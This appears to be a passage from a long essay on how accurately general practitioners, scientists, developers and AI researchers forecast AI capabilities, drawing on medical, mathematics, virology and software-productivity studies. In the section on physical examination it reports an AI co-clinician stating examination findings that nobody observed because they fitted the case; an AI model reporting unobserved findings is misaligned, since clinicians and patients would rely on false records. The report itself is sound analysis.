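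But these were general-purpose chatbots that developers have since replaced, and the participants were acting out a script. AMIE's designers built it to ask questions, check for missing information and read its summary back to the patient, and its list of possible diagnoses included the right one nine times out of ten. The two studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the missing-information argument looks strong against an ordinary chatbot and much weaker against software designed to take a patient's history.

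The argument about examination has held up better. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI co-clinician, which can see and hear the patient over video. Ten trainee doctors acted as patients in 20 scripted scenarios and scored each consultation as soon as it ended. Three primary care physicians conducted 30 consultations between them, and the AI co-clinician conducted another 30.

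| Part of the consultation | Doctors | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 84% | 73% |
| Physical examination | 73% | 51% |
| Spotting red flags | 87% | 67% |
| Triage | 92% | 92% |
| Treatment steps | 88% | 69% |

The system guided one "patient" through a shoulder test that revealed an injured rotator cuff, and it detected that another was using an inhaler wrongly. But it also told someone to follow its finger, although it has no finger. More worryingly, it sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, apparently because they fitted the case so far. The actors knew when they were talking to a human doctor, which may have affected their scores, but bias alone is unlikely to explain why the gap was so wide for examination and absent for triage.

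### Prognosis

A prognosis is a forecast, so scoring one means comparing it with what later happens to the patient. None of the 2025 and 2026 LLM studies described here scored LLMs and doctors side by side in this way.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* comes closest. It covers the records that senior doctors write after first seeing patients with acute poisoning. Raters scored two LLMs, DeepSeek and GPT-5.1, significantly higher than doctors on the prognosis section. The researchers suggest the models may have scored higher simply because their assessments were more comprehensive. An assessment that lists every possible complication can score well and still be wrong about whether the patient's liver will recover.

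Brodeur and colleagues also tested how well an early version of o1 estimated the probability that a patient had a disease, before and after a test result. They compared it with 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on five primary care cases. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than the model's. In a case of suspected heart disease, the model came substantially closer than the clinicians to the experts' reference figure for the probability after the test. This gives some support to the GPs who thought technology would match them at prognosis, because estimating a risk from incomplete evidence is a large part of that skill. But the study only tested estimates of whether patients had a disease at the time, not predictions of what would happen to them later.

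The GPs' question covered any future technology, so it also includes simple statistical formulas, which have a long record of equalling or beating clinicians' judgement. But a person usually has to supply the findings, and each formula covers only a narrow question, so formulas don't "fully replace" a GP who has to tell a frail 80-year-old what the next two years will look like. The doctors' objection about missing information applies here, but it should matter less than for diagnosis, because the basic facts are usually in the record by the time anyone makes a prognosis. If researchers began storing software's and GPs' predictions for the same patients today, they could compare the two for many conditions within a year or two.

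### Referral

LLMs can identify a patient's condition and still misjudge the level of care the patient needs. In the study by Bean and colleagues, LLMs given the complete scenario named a relevant condition almost every time but chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases. They had five options, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and three doctors had agreed unanimously on the right one. The LLMs' advice could also be erratic in conversation. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got a suggestion to lie down in a dark room.

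*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* reports the largest test. It compares the urgency levels that seven LLMs assigned to 39,375 real emergency patients with those assigned by doctors at a Greek university hospital. The two best models, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the doctors on 61.7% of patients. They scored 0.467 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. These scores may understate the models' ability because the study treats the doctors' decisions as the right answers, so software that was better than the doctors would score lower each time it correctly disagreed with them. The figures also don't show how often a second doctor would have agreed with the first, which is the comparison a planner would want.

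The AI co-clinician matched the doctors on triage in the video consultations, where the case writers had set the right answer in advance. Shah and colleagues note that text-based systems have sometimes done worse. With only 30 consultations on each side, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. Sending patients to hospital also seems easier than managing them. In a case of unstable angina, the system repeatedly cut the conversation short and told the patient to go to the emergency room, without naming the tests the patient needed.

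All these studies are mainly about urgency, which is only part of what the GPs were rating. A GP also decides whether a sore knee needs a surgeon or six weeks of exercise, and can tell the patient to come back on Thursday if it's no better. Waiting is a legitimate way to get missing information, and a single written or simulated case leaves it out. The doctors' reply is strong enough here that we can't say whether their forecast was right or wrong.

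### Treatment plans

On written cases, AI's biggest lead over doctors is in treatment. Brodeur and colleagues gave an early version of o1 five cases, each based on a real patient and followed by questions about what to do next. They marked the answers against a scheme developed by 25 medical experts. The model's median score was 89%. In an earlier study, doctors had scored 34% on the same cases using conventional resources, and 41% with access to the older model GPT-4.

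This result does not show that software is more than twice as good at treating people. It rests on only five cases, and this kind of marking scheme tends to reward completeness. A model will write down every reasonable step, while a busy doctor taking part in a study writes down the important ones. Even so, GPT-4 alone had scored only 42%, and it could presumably write at length too, so much of the newer model's gain must come from better answers.

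The Boston clinic study is more realistic. AMIE wrote a management plan for each patient after the chat, and the researchers kept these plans from the clinicians, so the comparison is cleaner than the one for diagnosis. An LLM put both sets of plans into a common format to disguise their origin, and other doctors then rated them. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of having met the patient, which any GP would also have.

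That result fits the GPs' argument that a treatment plan is partly a negotiation. A plan that ignores what the patient is prepared to do can be medically correct but impractical. In the video study, too, the AI's treatment advice was more often incomplete or vague than the doctors'. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) likewise says that AI is strong on diagnosis but doctors are still better at weighing treatment options.

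None of this measures whether patients get better. The largest trial to measure that, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work that GPs do in Britain, to work with or without an LLM that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the LLM lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the uncertainty range was from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They concluded that any benefit is probably modest.

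This trial tested the software as an aid to clinical officers, so it can't show whether the software could have replaced them, but its expert review offers a hint. A panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert, and judged its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The clinicians followed the advice in full in only 195 of these cases, and the panel judged 716 of their 1,000 decisions about the advice unjustified. Mostly sound advice can therefore have little measurable effect on patients if clinicians often don't follow it fully, and a forecaster who expected good advice to improve health would have overlooked this.

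### Empathic care

The GPs were most confident in their forecast about empathy, and the evidence so far supports it. In the video consultations, empathy was one of the areas where the AI co-clinician trailed the doctors most. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only three doctors took part, the actors knew which consultations were with a human, and when two actors played the same scenario, their empathy rankings agreed only moderately. Empathy was also the only one of the 14 categories on the general scoring sheet in which the AI co-clinician didn't significantly beat a rival system from OpenAI, so the extra medical reasoning that Google had added did little to improve it.

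Text is a more favourable setting for software. Shah and colleagues point out that in text-only consultations, earlier systems had matched or surpassed doctors on general scoring sheets of this kind. A chatbot loses nothing by communicating in text, but a doctor typing to a stranger loses tone of voice, eye contact and the ability to sit in silence for a moment. A high rating for a written reply therefore reflects only its wording, and the doctors' objection that this isn't care seems completely right.

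A polite, professional manner can also hide poor care. In the depression scenario, the AI co-clinician failed to screen properly for self-harm. The researchers noticed more generally that the system stayed professional and articulate even when it left out questions the case required. Human doctors tended to become less fluent when they were less sure of themselves, which at least gives the patient a warning.

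The patients who chatted with AMIE reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes to AI improved afterwards. That is some evidence against the idea that people can't bear to discuss their health with a machine. But they were volunteers who already had an appointment booked, and the study didn't compare AMIE with a human doing the same interview. A single chat also can't test the GPs' claim about the value of a doctor who has known the patient for years.

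### Documentation

The GPs were most optimistic about paperwork, which most of them expected technology to be able to take over by mid-2028. Their forecast appears to be on track, though software can't yet fully replace GPs at this task.

In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. Clinical officers with the LLM had about 1.7 times the odds of writing a comprehensive note, and similarly better odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. This is solid evidence from real clinics, but the clinicians wrote the notes and the LLM only gave advice.

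The evidence on software that writes clinical documents comes mostly from existing records. Bean and colleagues cite studies in which raters judged documents written by LLMs to be as good as doctors' or better. Results were similar in the study of poisoning records for most of what a ward-round note contains. The models did outstandingly well at summarising the case and listing alternative diagnoses, but the doctors were significantly better at stating what was wrong with the patient. GPT-5.1 tended to list the correct diagnosis among the alternatives and put a different one first, and a colleague reading the note might well act on the first one.

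The doctors' reply is weaker for documentation than for any other task. A note only has to record what happened in the room, so the software doesn't need to examine anyone or decide what to do. Brodeur and colleagues describe AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes, as increasingly pervasive. The remaining worry is that a note-writing system might fill in expected findings, as the AI co-clinician did. The medical record would then include examinations that never took place, and the next doctor would have no reason to doubt them. As long as a doctor has to read every note to catch such errors, the software is assisting doctors rather than replacing them, however well it writes. For the GPs who expected full replacement by mid-2028 to be right, that check would have to become unnecessary in less than two years.

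### Why "unlikely ever" can be refuted but never confirmed

These verdicts can't be turned into a score for the GPs, because the sceptics' answers were about what AI would "ever" do, which has no end date. One good study with live patients could count against the 489 GPs who were sceptical about diagnosis, but no number of years without such a study would prove them right.

A "never" forecast can be settled only by failing, so a list of settled cases will make the people who said "never" look like bad forecasters even if most of their forecasts still hold. Anyone compiling a record of such forecasts should allow for this bias. It is one reason why collections of foolish predictions about technology are uninformative.

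It is equally wrong to count each year in which software doesn't match GPs as a point for the sceptics. Fewer than nine years have passed since the survey, whose middle time band extended to 25 years. Of the 231 GPs who thought that software would match them at diagnosis, 149 expected it to take more than ten years. If software hasn't fully matched GPs by 2026, that fits the forecasts of nearly two-thirds of the optimists as well as those of the sceptics, so it hardly helps to choose between them.

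Only the boldest forecasts in the survey have passed their deadline. Fourteen GPs expected software to match them at diagnosis within four years, by mid-2022, and 197 expected the same for documentation. All the LLMs in the studies above came out after that date, so both groups were almost certainly too early. Because of the way the survey asked its questions, counting only expired deadlines would make the optimists look like poor forecasters, and counting only refuted "nevers" would eventually do the same to the sceptics.

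A surprise along the way can count against a sceptic before the final result is known. A GP who believed in 2018 that diagnosis depends on a sixth sense should have thought it very unlikely that a program would beat two experienced doctors on real emergency records by 2026. A GP who thought the hard part was getting the story out of the patient could have expected that result, and would have been more surprised by AMIE. The questionnaire had no question about either development, so nobody can say how many of the 489 sceptics have already seen something they thought wouldn't happen.

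## How much weight to give knowledge of the job

The British GPs' forecasts are hard to score because most of them had no date. In a handful of other cases, biologists, mathematicians and software developers predicted what AI would do in their own fields and gave a year or a number, and enough has happened since to check their forecasts. Radiology differs because an AI specialist made the forecast and the radiologists disputed it. These cases are too few to grade domain experts overall, but they suggest which parts of a forecast improve when the forecaster knows the job.

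### A virology test that software passed five years early

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (preventing outbreaks that people cause, by accident or on purpose) and 22 superforecasters when LLMs would reach various levels of skill. One question was when a model would do as well as the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting virology experiments. The median respondent expected this only after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

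More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They knew from experience how hard it is for a person to work out why an experiment has failed, but they were asked how soon software would do it on paper. The superforecasters, who mostly lacked this experience, made the same mistake, so knowing the job doesn't seem to have helped or hurt.

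Part of the mistake was misjudging what models could already do. FRI compared models with the virologists only after it had collected the forecasts, so respondents probably had no figures showing how close models already were to a top team. Someone who knew that the best model nearly matched one would have been unlikely to answer "after 2030". A planner can find out how current systems score and tell a domain expert before asking her for a date.

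The error could have been dangerous, because the experts thought the threshold mattered. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. A government that scheduled its safeguards by their date would have planned for the 2030s and been at least five years late.

This is one settled question out of many. FRI thinks models have probably also passed a second threshold, on long written answers about biological risks. Most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and some of those dates may still prove about right.

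### Mathematicians and FrontierMath

Around the end of 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, interviewed four mathematicians about when AI might do their work. Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds hold the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Evan Chen is an expert on mathematical competitions. All four thought AI could in principle automate mathematical research. Borcherds guessed that it would overtake humans in about ten years, though he was sure only that it would take more than one year and almost sure that it would take less than a hundred. Tao thought AI was very unlikely to do research unassisted within three or four years, but that it possibly could within a decade if somebody funded an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

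Epoch had just developed FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. It had three tiers, from undergraduate to research level, and Epoch later added a fourth that would challenge even an academic mathematician. According to Scientific American, only a small group of people in the world could have written the fourth tier's questions. The table's figure for April 2025 comes from Scientific American. The score at Tier 4's launch and the latest score come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the rest come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

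| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o4-mini | about 20% | – |
| July 2025 (launch of Tier 4) | best available | – | about 5% |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% |

So Tier 4 lasted about 14 months, though two facts about the benchmark complicate the comparison. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, including 28 of the original 48 in Tier 4. Epoch checked whether this helped GPT-5.4 Pro and found no sign that it did. The model solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Epoch also corrected the benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Wrong answers in the key prevent a model from getting full marks, so some of the last jump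 may come from the corrections.

We can't judge the four mathematicians' forecasts by these scores, because the forecasts were about research. FrontierMath problems have known answers, but researchers have to choose questions that may not have any. Epoch acknowledged that solving the problems was not quite the same as constructing original proofs. Tao's forecast of three or four years also runs until about 2028.

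The forecasts about research nevertheless look more cautious now than they did. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports two claims from the summer of 2026. A mathematician at Anthropic said that the company's model had found a counterexample to a well-known conjecture, and OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved ten major open problems. Companies choose which successes to announce, so these claims are weak evidence of how often the models fail. The article's reporter also spoke to more than 20 mathematicians, and a fair number said AI had helped their own research, though in limited ways. Epoch AI has since moved its tests towards unsolved questions, and its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. This should be a fairer test of what Tao and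 Borcherds had in mind.

The interviews show the limits of what the mathematicians knew. Gowers said that a Google system's results on Olympiad problems were "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Like the biologists, he had been wrong about what software could already do. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) says that few mathematicians had expected such good results so soon. Tao doubted that AI would soon do research because a model whose approach failed could not learn from the failure and adjust its strategy. He also pointed out that many research areas have only about a dozen relevant papers for a model to learn from. Both observations came from knowing how research works, and both described obstacles that AI developers could try to remove, but they were less useful for judging how long that would take.

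Borcherds relied on a comparison with chess. He recalled strong players telling him, decades earlier, that computers would never understand some things about the game. The computers kept improving, so he gave little weight to mathematicians who said the same about proofs. This is close to what superforecasters do when they ask how often similar things have happened, and he didn't need to be a great mathematician to do it.

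People without special knowledge of mathematics were also too cautious about FrontierMath. On the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders at one point gave a 4% chance to a top score of 90% or more by the end of 2026, and thought a score between 60% and 80% much more likely. If GPT-6 Astra's result stands, the 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.92.

### Beginners in a laboratory

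In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that matches top virologists on a written test also helps a beginner in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading LLMs of the time. They then counted how many people in each group completed a core set of tasks within eight weeks.

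Before the results were in, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts. The last column below divides the forecast for people with LLMs by the forecast for people without them.

| | Completed with internet only | Completed with internet and LLMs | Ratio |
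|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

Four of the 77 people with LLMs finished. The virologists' forecast amounted to about 31, and the superforecasters' to about 12. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

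The evidence that experts on viruses are worse at this than generalists is weak. With only 17 virologists, a few unusual answers can move the median a long way. Statisticians usually want a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the groups didn't differ. For virologists against everyone else, the p-value is 0.065 for the forecast with LLMs and 0.179 for the forecast without them. For superforecasters against all the domain experts, the values are 0.239 and 0.727. Parry and colleagues also resampled the forecasters many times and got the same ranking of the three groups in more than 75% of cases. They call the ranking robust, which seems too strong when up to a quarter of the resamples gave a different one.

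Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. Of the 15 most accurate people, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, about three would have been virologists. The researchers admit that the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, so this adds only a little evidence.

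What the virologists got wrong is more interesting than their rank. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed with no help from AI at all, more than four times the true rate. But they expected LLMs to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected LLMs to double it. The virologists therefore had the most modest view of the software's relative benefit, and they missed so badly mainly because they thought the work was easier for beginners than it is. People who have done something for years often forget what it was like to learn it. (The ratios compare medians, so they need not match what any individual virologist believed.)

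The trial was too small to show whose ratio was right. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four in one group and five in the other, and that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759). When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, the virologists' 1.3 and the superforecasters' 2.0. So although the trial is good evidence that the virologists overestimated beginners, it is poor evidence that they overestimated how much LLMs would help.

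A hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose it asks senior radiologists how well trainees will read scans with AI in 2030, and they predict that trainees will read 90% correctly. That forecast depends on their beliefs about both the software and the trainees. If the hospital also asks how well trainees read scans now, it can compare the answer with its own records and correct the forecast.

Three months after the first survey, FRI surveyed its 77 forecasters again, and 65 responded. Knowing the trial's results, they expected 7% of people with LLMs to succeed if somebody repeated it in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, which is a narrow range given that the earlier result depended on four people and the models have changed so much since. The forecasters may have overcorrected for expecting too much from LLMs in 2025.

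### Developers who thought AI made them faster

Software developers in one trial had an advantage that the virologists lacked, because they were forecasting their own performance at their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran with 16 developers in early 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long they took.

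The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 AI specialists to predict the result. These outsiders received detailed information about the trial and could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer, or $100 in some cases.

| | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| AI specialists' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
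| Measured result | 19% more |

All three groups got the direction wrong, and even the developers, who were closest, missed by 43 percentage points. Knowing the job seems to have made the developers somewhat less optimistic than the people who knew about machine learning. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, the people closest to the work made the least accurate forecasts.

The developers' estimates of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. But they misjudged how AI would change those times, even after weeks of using the tools. Each developer did a task only once, either with AI or without it, and never found out how long it would have taken the other way, so practice taught her little about the effect of AI.

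Becker and colleagues found some evidence for five explanations. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best, perhaps because an expert has less to gain from help. Some said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up from years on a project. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as speculative, because 16 developers are too few to separate one cause from another.

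The result is also uncertain. The plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, and the study covered experts working on large, old and complicated projects with the tools of early 2025. The researchers warn against extending the result to other kinds of programming or to later AI.

METR's follow-up trial shows why the warning was needed. It began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The original developers now took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both estimates unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most,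 so METR thinks the true saving is likely to be larger.

An 18% saving is close to the 24% that the developers forecast for early 2025. The range is so wide that this may be a coincidence, but it is quite possible that they were roughly right except for being about a year too early. A one-year error would matter to a company deciding what to buy that spring, but much less to a medical school planning for the 2040s.

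People's own reports have since become more enthusiastic. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI let them work three times as fast. They thought the value of their work had risen less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people take on extra jobs that AI makes quick but that matter less. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

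METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier trial and had lowered their estimates accordingly. They may also do different work, or have corrected too far. If METR's explanation is right, a single good measurement led the staff to lower their estimates, which months of using AI tools had not led the developers to do.

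### Radiologists and Geoffrey Hinton

Radiology gives the best evidence for listening to people who know the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because, he said, it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the kind of machine learning he had helped to develop, would do better than them within five years. The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten years, but that there were plenty of radiologists already. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, recalls that he compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down.

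Hinton's remark combined a forecast about capability with advice about jobs, and the forecast was partly right. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Regulators have since cleared many more products. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) counts 25 on the US market in 2016, and Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* puts the later total above 700. But most results like CheXNet's concern one disease or a few kinds of abnormality, while a radiologist has to deal with whatever the scan shows. Models can also lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital.

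The advice about jobs was bad. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, the radiology staff grew by 55%, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. There still aren't enough radiologists. In May 2026, one recruiting site listed 7,469 vacancies, about a fifth of them open for more than 60 days.

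Specialist training in radiology often takes five or six years. If medical schools and hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, they would now lack the radiologists who started training then and qualified around 2022. The writer in The New Republic, a doctor in training, knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

Radiologists have objected mainly that reading scans is only part of their work. They also consult other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images, according to Slashdot's summary of the Works in Progress article. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded a company that sells AI to radiologists, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that replacing the whole profession had never made much sense as an idea. His company's software drafts the conclusions of reports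 and is meant to save a radiologist close to an hour per shift.

Another objection is that AI gives radiologists little help in practice. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, compares current AI to a backseat driver who points out everything on the road. He saves little effort if he has to check every finding because he is responsible for mistakes. He told a reporter, in an article that MedicalBrief summarises, that only extremely accurate software would let radiologists step away, so his objection depends on how accurate the software is. His objection fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists with AI predictions did no better on average than those without them.

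Radiologists may not deserve full credit. Most of these comments date from recent years, when the profession had clearly survived. Nobody seems to have asked a representative group of radiologists for probabilities in 2016, so we can't tell how many privately agreed with Hinton. They also had an obvious interest in the answer.

Much of the growth in jobs also had causes other than the variety of the work. Americans got older and more of them had health insurance, so they needed more scans. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made scans cheaper and quicker to produce. The main public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. A radiologist who said in 2016 that her job was safe because a computer can't comfort a patient would have been right that it was safe, but largely wrong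 about the reason.

The 36% figure also limits the argument about the rest of the job. If software took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, hospitals would need about a third fewer hours of radiologists' time, which is a large cut, though far from the end of the profession. The remaining work would have to grow by more than half to keep every radiologist fully employed. Herpfer expects doctors to spend the time they save on their other tasks, and so far rising demand has kept them busy. Neither is guaranteed to hold for the whole career of a student who starts now.

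In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports his new view that a combination of AI and a radiologist will interpret most medical images, and that AI will make radiologists much more efficient as well as more accurate. This forecast is easier to defend, partly because it has no date. His explanation is reasonable for the capability forecast, but it doesn't justify the advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if reading images was nearly all they did.

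In a passage from the same newspaper, quoted in New Savanna (2025), the labour economist David Autor makes the general point that predictions about AI taking jobs often underestimate how complex people's work is. Hinton knew far more than the radiologists about what neural networks would soon do, but he was wrong about how radiologists spend their working week, which any of them could have told him.

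### Whether domain experts make predictable errors

These cases suggest that domain experts underestimate how well AI will do on tests, overestimate how much it will help in practice, and know best what a job involves beyond the part that software can be tested on. A planner who accepted this would move the experts' dates for test scores earlier, lower their estimates of practical benefit, and trust their descriptions of the work. The evidence supports some of these adjustments better than others.

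The biologists' virology forecast was clearly too late, and many mathematicians were surprised by how quickly AI improved. But the superforecasters were also too late on virology, and the Manifold traders were too low on FrontierMath. So the error seems to be common among people who don't follow AI closely, or perhaps among nearly everyone when a benchmark improves unusually fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts of a group with more knowledge of AI were mostly accurate on five benchmarks. Those benchmarks tested skills used in AI research, so they are only loosely comparable to virology.

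A model can prove a late date wrong early, just as it can a forecast of "never", but nobody can yet confirm a forecast of 2035. The biologists still missed by more than five years, but because of this asymmetry one can't subtract their error from every other expert's date.

The claim that domain experts expect too much help from AI in practice is weaker. It rests on two trials with AI from 2025. In one, the virologists' main error was about beginners, and in the other, the developers were less optimistic than the AI specialists and the economists. The claim also doesn't fit Jha, who was sceptical about AI assistance, or the health informaticians who expected AI to leave doctors' paperwork almost unchanged. In both trials, people of all kinds expected AI to help more than it did. A planner therefore has good reason to discount early claims of practical benefit, but little reason to discount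 a doctor's more than anyone else's.

Even that discount may not be justified for long. If METR is right that AI was probably saving developers time by early 2026, a planner who had permanently marked down developers' forecasts would soon have been too pessimistic. If AI is slow to help in practice, that is a reason to forecast later dates, but it doesn't show that AI will never help. A delay of a year or two hardly matters for a forecast that looks twenty years ahead.

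Of the three, knowledge of what the job contains has the best support, and it is the only one on which domain experts clearly knew more than others. Radiologists knew how they spent their time, developers could tell which of their tasks would take longest, and Tao could name the step in research at which the models of 2024 failed. None of this shows when software will be able to do the work, and the case of the virologists shows that experts don't always know how other people would manage the same work. But a planner can use it to work out what software would have to do before a job could disappear. In 2016 a medical school could have asked its radiologists what they did besides reading scans, and their answers would have been a better reason to keep training students than any prediction they made about neural networks.

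## How much weight to give knowledge of machine learning

AI specialists seem to have a modest advantage in forecasting what AI will be able to do in the next few years, though very little of the evidence compares them with anyone else. Hinton's forecast about radiology shows that an eminent specialist can be badly wrong, but it was only one man's remark. Several surveys and one large tournament have since asked many people about many capabilities. Some of those forecasts can now be scored, and nearly everyone underestimated what the software would be able to do.

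### What machine-learning researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when software would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry and winning at the video game StarCraft. For each task, the researchers estimated the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it was "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

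Levermore (2023) went through the list in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, and judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had happened. To allow for the extra year in the definition of "feasible", he scored what the researchers had expected after five and a half years. He used their median answers and rounded down, so if they gave a task a 10% chance after 3 years and a 50% chance after 10, he counted their forecast as 10%. That left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. Six of the 24 had happened, as had three of the seven and the one at 90%.

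These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore also worked out what the researchers would have scored if all their dates had been earlier or later.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.26 (0.27 in his detailed results) |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| What the researchers said | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

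He concluded that the researchers had done fairly well and that people who doubted their forecasts should doubt them slightly less.

A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time and the 0.31 for predicting that none of the tasks would happen. But giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. That comparison is harsh, because nobody in 2016 knew that 31% of the tasks would happen by 2023, but it suggests that the researchers' skill lay in judging the overall pace. Levermore estimates that they expected about nine of the tasks to have happened, close to his count of ten.

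The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would do first. Levermore saw slight evidence that they knew which areas would move fastest, because shuffling their forecasts at random among the tasks gave a worse score, 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average score across all possible shuffles of his table is better, at about 0.27. Roughly one shuffle in ten does as well as the real forecasts.

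The table shows seven tasks whose even-chance dates have now passed, with Levermore's verdicts from February 2023.

| Task | Even chance by | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Yes |
| Win at Angry Birds | 2020 | No |
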